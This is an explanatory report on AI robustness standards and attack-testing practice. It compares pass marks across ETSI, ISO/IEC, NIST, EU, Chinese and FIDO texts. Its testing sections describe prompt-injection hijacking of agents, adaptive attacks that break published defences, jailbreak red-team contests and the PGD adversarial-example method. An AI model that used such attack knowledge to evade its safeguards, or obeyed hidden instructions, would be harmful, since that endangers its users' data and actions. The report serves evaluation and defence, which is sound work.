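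Under this procedure, the organisation specifies its robustness objectives and metrics, and the "perturbations" (changes to inputs or conditions) that the network should tolerate. It then tests each part of the intended domain against the corresponding threshold. It must measure the effect of each perturbation separately where possible, and must also test meaningful combinations.

A maker of road-sign software might set a limit of 5 points on the drop in accuracy, then find acceptable drops of 2 points in rain and 3 points at dusk. If accuracy drops by 9 points in rain at dusk, the software fails, which separate tests would have missed. The draft therefore rules out some weak tests, even though the maker chose the limit.

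The draft lists measurements ranging from simple drops in performance to curvature analysis, without prescribing one for a given kind of system. Its life-cycle clause requires the organisation to check whether the network meets its thresholds, but doesn't specify what to do if the network fails to meet them.

This procedure suits natural change better than attacks, because a company can meet its threshold by showing that random noise lowers average accuracy only slightly. ISO/IEC includes a separate part on measuring adversarial robustness, which at least treats attack as a distinct problem. But the general procedure lets an organisation choose its own perturbations and does not require any of them to be hostile.

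### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST documents

The management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on verification and validation that requires an organisation to define and document its measures and "specify criteria for their use". The organisation chooses the method, the metric and the pass mark. The control doesn't mention any specific attacks. The accompanying guidance mentions threats such as data poisoning and model stealing, but organisations aren't required to follow it.

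A company can leave out a control if it justifies the exclusion. If it keeps the control and its system misses the criterion the company set, the standard's general rules on nonconformity require the company to correct the problem and deal with its causes. A certified company should therefore be able to show an auditor a criterion and a record of what it did when a system missed it. Customers can't tell from the certificate whether the criterion was strict.

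NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers adversarial attacks even more briefly. Measure 2.7 calls for a system's security and resilience to be "evaluated and documented". The company identifies the relevant risks in an earlier step and chooses its own metrics. The framework sets no pass mark, stating that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It recommends testing before deployment and regularly during operation, but gives no interval. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework, but the changes it named concerned misinformation, diversity and climate change, not security testing.

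NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the framework, covers attacks in much more detail. Under Measure 2.7, it suggests red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and lists attacks to try, including prompt injection, adversarial examples, data poisoning, membership inference, model extraction and "sponge examples", inputs designed to use up a system's computing resources. It also recommends checking that fine-tuning (further training on new data) hasn't weakened a model's safeguards.

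The Profile recommends that companies set "minimum thresholds" as a pass mark and use them when deciding whether to release a system. This is better than a general call for testing, because a company that follows the advice must decide in advance what would stop a release. But like ISO/IEC's draft, the Profile lets the company choose the threshold, and under the Profile even setting one is voluntary.

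NIST's attack taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens. A standards committee could use it to write a precise threat model, for example "an attacker with no access to the model's weights who can place text in documents the system retrieves". But the taxonomy is a vocabulary and contains no requirements for a company to meet, so a statement that a system has been "tested in line with" it means only that the company used its terms to describe the attacks.

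### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act itself requires providers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The chapter mainly addresses whether a model could help cause large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons, so adversarial attacks matter mostly as a way around the model's safeguards.

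Signatories must make those safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The code's examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions, and fine-tuning that removes the restrictions. Providers must use evaluation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", and the code lists options such as red-teaming without prescribing a protocol. Testers must also try as hard to draw out dangerous behaviour as realistic attackers would. This requirement sets a minimum for the threat model, which ETSI's provisions do not, but providers still decide which attackers are realistic.

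Each provider again sets its own pass mark. It defines tiers of risk, which must be measurable, decides which levels are acceptable and adds a safety margin. It must also give this framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office can therefore see the thresholds and object to them, which a buyer reading an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't do.

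The code stands out for its strict consequences after a failure. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. Because the test is flexible, a provider with a demanding threshold could have to delay a release while a competitor with a lenient one proceeds.

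### The texts compared

The table covers texts that call on companies to test a system or to set criteria for testing it. It leaves out the method reports, the standard on formal methods and NIST's taxonomy. "Delegated" means the company sets the value.

| Text | Attack covered | Test method | Metric | Pass mark | Timing | Action after failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18282 (draft; wording of requirements not public) | Five types, plus generative AI | Has a subclause | No heading | Has a subclause; probably delegated | Has a subclause | Headings for response and resolution |
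| ETSI EN 304 223 | Examples only | Omitted | Omitted | Delegated, as risk tolerance | Fixed: before release and deployment | Partly fixed: disclose unresolved threats |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (draft) | Delegated | Menu of methods | Delegated | Delegated, with justification | Stages fixed; frequency delegated | Omitted from the life-cycle clause |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Examples in guidance | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated | General duty to correct |
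| NIST framework, Measure 2.7 | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated | Before deployment, then "regularly" | Delegated |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Detailed list | Red-teaming, without a protocol | Examples only | Delegated | "Regularly" | Delegated, as a release decision |
| EU code of practice | Examples only | Delegated, but "state-of-the-art" | Delegated | Delegated, with a safety margin | Fixed: before release | Fixed: do not proceed |

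Combining several texts fills some of the gaps. The provider of an office assistant could take its list of attacks from the Generative AI Profile, its tools from ETSI's guide, its test dates from EN 304 223 and its rule on stopping a release from the code of practice. It would then have most of a concrete requirement, but it would still have to decide how many hidden instructions to test and how many of them the assistant may carry out.

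The texts with the most detail on attacks tend to be the least binding. A company can ignore the Generative AI Profile and ETSI's technical reports without breaching anything. prEN 18282 could change this because it has a detailed structure and a route to legal effect. Whether it does depends on what its subclauses on test design, attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria require.

### Texts in preparation

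More detail may come from documents that standards bodies and agencies are still writing. When ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223, it said it was planning a report, TR 104 159, with more prescriptive specifications for generative AI. As a technical report, it would probably guide companies without binding them. A specification on conformity assessment, TS 104 216, may matter more because it concerns how an assessor decides whether a company has met the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. To be useful, it will have to specify what evidence shows that a system can "withstand" an attack.

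In August 2025, NIST published plans for security control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. Many controls in the catalogue leave details for each organisation to decide. The penetration testing control, for example, requires tests at an "organization-defined frequency" on systems the organisation chooses. An overlay can specify these details, for instance by requiring a test every 90 days on every AI agent that can send email. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so requirements specified in an overlay could become binding on them without a new law. Each agency will still decide any details the overlay leaves open.

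## How engineers test resistance to attack

Engineers follow roughly the same steps whether a system reads road signs or email. They choose a threat model, choose or build attacks, run them, compute a metric, estimate its uncertainty, and test again when the system changes. Researchers have agreed on enough of the details for image classifiers that one laboratory can check another's result. They haven't yet done so for language models and agents, and two tests of the same defence can give attack success rates as different as 1 percent and 95 percent.

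### Choosing the attacker

A tester first decides how much the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a language model. A white-box attacker can inspect the model itself. One kind of black-box attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and the other sees only the finished text.

An attack's success also depends on whether the attacker knows about the defences. MELON, a defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from a document it read, so MELON raises an alarm. An attack program succeeded 76 percent of the time when given no information about MELON and 95 percent of the time when given full details of its design.

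The tester must also decide how much effort to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, as security researchers usually do. In their view, a defence that can be broken by a cluster of ordinary processors within 24 hours isn't secure in the way that encryption is. A company with a low-stakes product could reasonably assume a weaker attacker, but its result would then hold only for attackers that weak.

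### Image classifiers

For a classifier, the threat model can be a single number, ε, the most that an attacker may change each colour value in an image. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images for which

f(x′) = y for every x′ in which |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for each colour value j,

where f is the classifier, x the original image and y its correct label. One altered image that gets a wrong label is enough to make x count as a failure. Ordinary accuracy is the special case ε = 0. The definition is stricter than the property in the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods, which a classifier also satisfies if it gives every version of an image the same wrong label.

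*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 as the usual benchmark. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories. Computers store each colour value in a photograph as a number from 0 to 255, and ε = 8/255 means the attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps, or about 3 percent of the range. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 such values, so there are far too many combinations of changes to test them all.

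Testers therefore search for a failure, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error changes as each colour value changes.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the error.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its value in the original image, move it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
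5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the classifier gives a wrong label or the allotted steps run out.

Each round computes x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y))), where L measures the error, α is the step size and Π is the projection.

A PGD test can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it, because PGD can miss failures but any wrong label it finds is a real one. The error can be large. Some defences make the gradient uninformative, for example by rounding the input so that tiny changes have no effect. PGD then has no useful gradient to follow, so the classifier looks robust, a problem known as gradient masking. Talluri recounts that Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference after identifying this problem.

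Croce and Hein responded in 2020 with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and the third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes patches of the image at random. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so researchers can't weaken it by accident. Croce and Hein used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

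AutoAttack at a stated ε specifies three of the six parts of an operational requirement: the attack, the test method and the metric. A standard could adopt it and add a pass mark, timing and an action after failure. But Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack also tests only small changes to the input, which leaves out many kinds of attack. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing.

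Certified robustness avoids the problem of missed attacks, because it rests on a proof. Formal methods supply one kind of proof, and randomised smoothing supplies another that is practical for larger networks. The engineer adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no change to the original image smaller than

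R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The engineer has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

For example, if colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then R is about 0.64. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that allows a change of about 3 steps out of 255 in each value. The usual benchmark attack allows a change of 8 steps in every value, which has a length of 1.74, more than R, so this certificate does not cover it. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must process many noisy copies of every image it labels. Certificates are therefore often limited to small changes. Attack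 tests cover larger changes but cannot prove that a model resists them. The software that checks proofs also needs testing, since Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

### Language models and agents

Text has no good equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an attacker who hides an instruction in a document doesn't need to keep the change small. Testers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

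Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, note that the attack success rate varies between sessions, so a tester should average over several. The rate also depends on whether the attacks suit the application. A bank's chatbot might score well against attacks that have nothing to do with banking, so they warn against comparing different applications on this rate alone.

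*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes one of the clearest examples of such a test. The test uses AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

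CAISI tested an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. Because the team held tasks back, the increase can't come from fitting the attack to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker might succeed without knowing much about the agent's surroundings.

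A static test runs the same attacks on every system. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs or adjusts the attack for a particular system or defence. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a developer can train a model to resist the listed attacks, and real attackers can use others.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. In most of their automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes attacks, tries them, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, whereas the originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero.

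Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model focused on its user's request by marking the trusted text or by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate was 2 percent for static attacks and 96 percent for adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of four separate attack detectors, let through 71 percent of adaptive attacks.

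These figures are good evidence that the original tests were too weak. They are not a reliable way to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's own benchmark and warn against comparing the rates. The researchers also didn't study how few resources an attacker would need to get the same results. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a defence that stops most of those attackers may be worth having.

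People remain an important source of attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on a selection of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A company that relied only on the search would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses, although the comparison favours the participants because it combines the attempts of hundreds of people.

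CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another contest, run by the security firm Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and every model was compromised at least once. All 13 would therefore have failed a requirement that no attack ever succeed, though attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. So if a company builds a test set by attacking a weak model, the test will probably overstate how well a strong model resists attack.

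Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In AgentDojo, a program can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. For harmful text, testers often use another language model as the judge. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool the judge too, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

An average success rate across different attacks can hide the most important failures. CAISI tested five attacks, ranging from making an agent send a harmless email to making it run a malicious program, and found an average success rate of 57 percent, with large differences between tasks. An agent that always ran the malicious program but resisted the other four attacks would average only 20 percent, yet it would be more dangerous than the one CAISI tested.

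Finally, a useful report includes performance on ordinary work, because a system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. The attack success rate also doesn't count the damage an attacker can do by stopping an agent from doing its job. Talluri cites AgentDojo results in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69 percent of its users' tasks without an attack and 45 percent under attack.

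### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the office assistant, where p is 2 percent, that chance is 18 percent over 10 attempts and 87 percent over 100.

Repeated attacks on real models succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the Anthropic model, released in 2025, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within 10 and 63 percent within 100. Independent attempts with the same 4.7 percent success rate would have succeeded about 38 percent of the time within 10 and 99 percent within 100.

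The main reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 2 percent of the time across 100 scenarios because they always work in two scenarios and never work in the other 98. An attacker who tries each scenario 100 times still breaks only two, so the rate stays at 2 percent. If every scenario had a 2 percent chance of breaking on each attempt, the attacker would break about 87 of them. Real systems are somewhere in between. As long as the attacker repeats the same attack, differences between scenarios always make the true figure lower than the formula predicts.

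Attackers who learn from their failures may become more likely to succeed with each attempt, but repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice and block them. Testers have to measure the net effect because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt success rate. When CAISI ran each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

### What a clean result proves

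A test without a single success puts only an upper limit on the true success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit at 95 percent confidence is the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. The limit is 5.8 percent for 50 attempts and about 1 percent for 300, or roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

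A test with a few successful attacks also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The invented office assistant from the start could pass with 10 successful attacks out of 500, or 2 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that result runs from roughly 1 to 3.7 percent. If the true attack success rate were exactly 2 percent, the assistant would pass some repetitions of the test and fail others.

These calculations assume independent attempts, so they give too narrow a range if the tester repeats attempts in the same scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 includes a browser test with 110 scenarios and 10 attempts in each. With all safeguards on, no attack succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.27 percent. If the 10 attempts in a scenario always succeeded or failed together, the test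 would have only 110 independent results, and the limit would be 2.7 percent.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Running the static attacks on Spotlighting thousands of times would have estimated their success rate precisely, at about 1 percent, but the adaptive attack would still have succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. In its September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly noted that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

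### Results from late 2026

AI laboratories publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, contains several prompt injection tests. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The safeguards in the last column are detectors for hidden instructions and, in the browser test, a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

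| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without these safeguards | With them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, older attack program | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attack program | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

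In a fifth test, Gray Swan ran a benchmark of 1,804 attacks it had selected from its public competitions. Without the special safeguards, the success rate was 0.1 percent for one attempt and 1.0 percent within 15 attempts.

The success rate for one model thus ranges from 0.1 to 57 percent depending on the test. The order of the risks also changes, so someone who saw only one of these tests could easily protect the wrong product. In Gray Swan's benchmark, computer use was the weakest area, with a success rate of 4.1 percent within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for coding. With the attack programs, coding was far weaker than computer use.

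Anthropic calls the threat model in the coding tests deliberately permissive because Gray Swan trained the attack programs on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test. Real attackers don't usually know the exact situation they will face. But Gray Swan trained the older program against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1, which made the test easier for the model than a fully adaptive one. CAISI did the reverse in 2025, when it attacked the actual model and then measured success on tasks it had held back. Both designs are valid, but the older program's test measures whether attacks transfer to a new model, while CAISI's measures whether they transfer to new tasks.

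The coding results also show that it can be hard to tell which system a test measured. Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends requests related to cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attack program, 95 percent of the requests that got a valid response went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger program, and no attack succeeded in either set.

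By the formula above, 2,826 clean results put the upper limit at about 0.1 percent. But the filter determined which requests the new model answered, and it may have sent the most dangerous ones elsewhere. The 57 percent figure is therefore a reasonable measure of what a user of the product would have faced under that attack, but not of the new model alone.

This is also a good reason to retest after changes outside the model. A company that adjusted its cybersecurity filter could change its system's resistance to prompt injection without changing the model or intending to affect that resistance. Settings can cause errors too. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled in earlier cards as having the model's extended reasoning switched off had used it, because a default had changed. In November Anthropic released a successor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and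 the September figures can't be assumed to apply to it.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 on 3 August 2026. The main version, Sol, failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find them. Instructions hidden in emails, webpages or other material worked more often, on average 3.77 percent of the time for Sol, 3.32 percent for the Terra version and 2.94 percent for the Luna version.

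Sol's 3.77 and Fable 5.1's 9.26 and 0.1 don't show which model is safer, because the two companies used different attacks and scenarios. The figures also don't apply to OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, but resisting a user who wants forbidden content is a different task from ignoring an instruction in a webpage.

Gray Swan's benchmark allows a better comparison between companies because an outside firm ran the same attacks on all the models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. Most others were between 24 and 53 percent. However, Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also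 left out models that people had attacked in the competitions, since attacks tailored to a model tend to make it look worse than the rest. The gaps are large enough that these limitations probably don't explain the whole result, but they could change the order of models with similar scores.

### What two reports must state before anyone can compare them

The table lists the choices that changed results in the tests above. Its last column covers the published standards and frameworks, plus the public parts of prEN 18282, the EU's draft cybersecurity standard.

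| Choice | What a report should state | In the standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Access to the model, knowledge of its defences, computing budget | Mostly open; the EU code of practice requires realistic effort, and prEN 18282 has a subclause on knowledge |
| Attacks | Static, adaptive or human; which system the testers developed them against; whether they held tasks back | Several texts list types of attack, but the choice of actual attacks is open |
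| System | Model version, settings, tools, safeguards and any fallback model | Partly fixed: ETSI requires operators to test before deployment, but the configuration is open |
| Success | The attacker's goal, and who or what judged the result | Open |
| Attempts | Number of scenarios, attempts in each, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios | Open |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and what the testers treated as independent | Open |
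| Ordinary work | Performance without attacks, and the rate of false alarms | Open |
| Date | When the test took place and what has changed since | Tests before release or deployment are common; few texts fix a later interval |

A pass mark means little until a standard settles these choices. If the office assistant's limit of 2 percent applied to successful attempts, Fable 5.1 would pass on operating a computer. On coding with safeguards, it would fail against both the older attack program, at 2.05 percent, and the stronger one, at 12.80 percent. If the standard counted scenarios instead, the model would also fail on operating a computer, because attacks succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios.

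## Where pass marks exist and how they work

The EU's draft standard on risk management lets the company set its own pass mark, as do the NIST frameworks and ISO/IEC 42001. China's standard for generative AI and a certification scheme for face and fingerprint recognition both set numerical pass marks, so they can help show what a fixed pass mark achieves and what it misses.

### Deriving a limit from the risk

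CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228 that went to public enquiry in May, defines risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Providers must set "objective criteria" for the risk they will accept, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate processes for setting criteria for the risk that remains after safety measures and for the remaining risk of the system as a whole.

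Turning such a criterion into a limit for an attack test takes some arithmetic. Suppose the provider of the office assistant decides to accept at most H thefts of email per customer per year, and expects each customer's assistant to read N documents with hidden instructions in that time. The attack success rate p must then satisfy

p ≤ H / N.

If the provider accepts one theft a year per 1,000 customers (H = 0.001) and expects two hostile documents per customer (N = 2), the limit is 0.05 percent. If it expects one hostile document per ten customers (N = 0.1), the limit is 1 percent, which is 20 times looser. Both limits are objective in that anyone can check a test result against them, but they depend on a guess about N.

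A company can measure N for natural change, as when a maker of road-sign software counts how many faded signs a car passes. For attacks, N depends partly on p, because attackers will send more hostile documents once they learn that one works. A provider that estimates N from a year with few attacks will set its limit too high.

Deriving the limit still has the advantage that it can fit the product. An assistant that only summarises documents can tolerate more successful attacks than one that can send email, so a single limit for both would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

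### China's question banks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but it supports the official registration of public AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, so their providers have a strong reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

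The standard developed from SAC/TC260's technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). According to AGORA's copy of the translation, that document provided "safety assessment requirements". The 2025 standard puts the assessment methods in an appendix marked "for reference".

Whoever carries out the assessment, which may be the provider itself, first builds three banks of questions and then samples from them.

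| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content | 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The assessor must update all three question banks at least once a month. The questions that the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, along with gender and health. They detect models that pass the other tests by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

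The 90 percent mark is the only one that appears in both the appendix and the main text, which states it as a "shall". The two refusal rates appear only in the appendix. The main text requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

The 31 risks include nine kinds of discrimination and eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services such as medical information. Other countries wouldn't adopt the whole list, but they could use the method with a different list.

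Every service must meet the same pass mark, but the test varies. The 2,000-question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. The assessor chooses the topics of the other 870 and the difficulty of all 2,000, so two services that both score 92 percent may have answered very different questions.

Averaging over all the risks can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism, and a service gives a harmful answer to all 50 but handles everything else perfectly. Its expected score is 97.5 percent. If the 500 questions it should refuse include the minimum of 20 on that topic, its expected refusal rate is 96 percent, so it would probably pass both tests.

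These tests mainly measure content safety, meaning how a service responds to harmful questions, including ones that openly try to elicit illegal content. The test method doesn't require the assessor to disguise a request, adapt it after a refusal or hide an instruction in a document, so a model that passes could still be jailbroken.

China's standard covers attacks in a separate clause, which requires providers to monitor inputs continuously to prevent "injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks". The clause has no pass mark. The assessor checks compliance by reviewing documents to see whether the provider has a monitoring system, a method for detecting malicious inputs, and logs or records. The assessor also relies on documents to check for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model. The standard is therefore about as general on resistance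 to attack as the European and American texts.

### How chance affects a pass

A sample of 1,000 questions gives only an estimate of how a service behaves. If 900 answers are acceptable, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88.1 to 91.9 percent.

A service near the line can therefore pass or fail by chance:

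| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of at least 900 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 88% | About 3% |
| 89% | About 17% |
| 90% | Slightly over 50% |
| 91% | About 88% |

If a provider with a true rate of 89 percent could draw three fresh samples and report the best, it would have more than a 40 percent chance of passing that check. Requiring providers to pass both a human and an automated check makes a lucky pass less likely but an unlucky failure more likely.

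These figures treat the questions as a random sample of everything users might ask, because the test is meant to measure performance across that whole range. If the aim were only to estimate the score on a particular bank of 2,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about 1.3 points, because the sample would contain half the bank.

A standard can allow for chance by requiring a result somewhat better than the limit. A service would need about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000 to show with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is at least 90 percent. China's standard compares the observed rate with 90 percent without allowing for chance.

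### Fake faces and fingerprints

In a presentation attack, someone shows a fake to a biometric sensor, such as a printed photo, a silicone mask or a gelatin fingerprint. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), numbered ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines how to measure resistance to these attacks. Its main metrics are:

- **APCER**, the share of fakes of one kind that the detector mistakes for a real person.
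- **BPCER**, the share of genuine attempts that the detector mistakes for fakes.
- **IAPAR**, the share of fakes of one kind that the whole system accepts. The fake has to get past the detector and also match the victim.
- **RIAPAR**, which is IAPAR plus the share of genuine users the system rejects. A system that rejected everyone would have a perfect IAPAR of 0 but a RIAPAR of 100 percent.

IAPAR is the attack success rate calculated separately for each kind of fake. ISO/IEC uses an example to explain why the rates are kept separate. A system that detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth detects 90 percent overall, but it is less secure than a system that detects 85 percent of each kind, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time.

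The limits come from the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or face instead of a password. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two programmes. One certifies the biometric component of a login device, and the other certifies software that compares a selfie with an identity document. An accredited laboratory runs the attack test in both:

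1. It enrols 15 people.
2. It chooses 14 kinds of fake, six at the easier Level A and eight at Level B. Four of the Level B kinds must suit the technology of the product under test.
3. It makes a fake of each kind for each person, 210 in all, and checks that they work as intended.
4. It tries each fake 10 times, which gives 150 attempts for each kind and 2,100 in total. The vendor can't change the product's settings during the test.
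5. It counts how many fakes the system accepts.

| Certification | Limit for each kind of fake | Limit over all kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login component, levels 1 and 1+ | 15%, or 22 of 150 | None |
| Login component, levels 2 and 2+ | 7%, or 10 of 150 | None |
| Selfie check | 7%, or 10 of 150 | 4%, or 84 of 2,100 |

A product that misses any mandatory limit doesn't get the certificate. The requirements specify the test method, the metric, the pass mark, the consequence of failure, and the number and difficulty of the attacks. The laboratory chooses the specific fakes, subject to FIDO's approval.

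FIDO also limits the false accept rate, which is how often the system accepts a stranger who uses their own face or finger and isn't trying to deceive it. This limit does allow for chance, because the upper end of an 80 percent confidence interval has to be below it. At the strictest level for login components, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The same product can pass while accepting 7 percent of fakes of a given kind, or about 1 in 14. The FIDO Alliance warns that the false accept rate can't be used to judge how a product handles deliberate attacks. The same caution applies to China's 90 percent mark.

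### What fixed numbers gain

A fixed limit makes certificates comparable. FIDO records each login component's level in its certificate and in a database, so a bank can accept only devices that met the 7 percent limit. The benefit is smaller in China's case because the questions differ between assessments.

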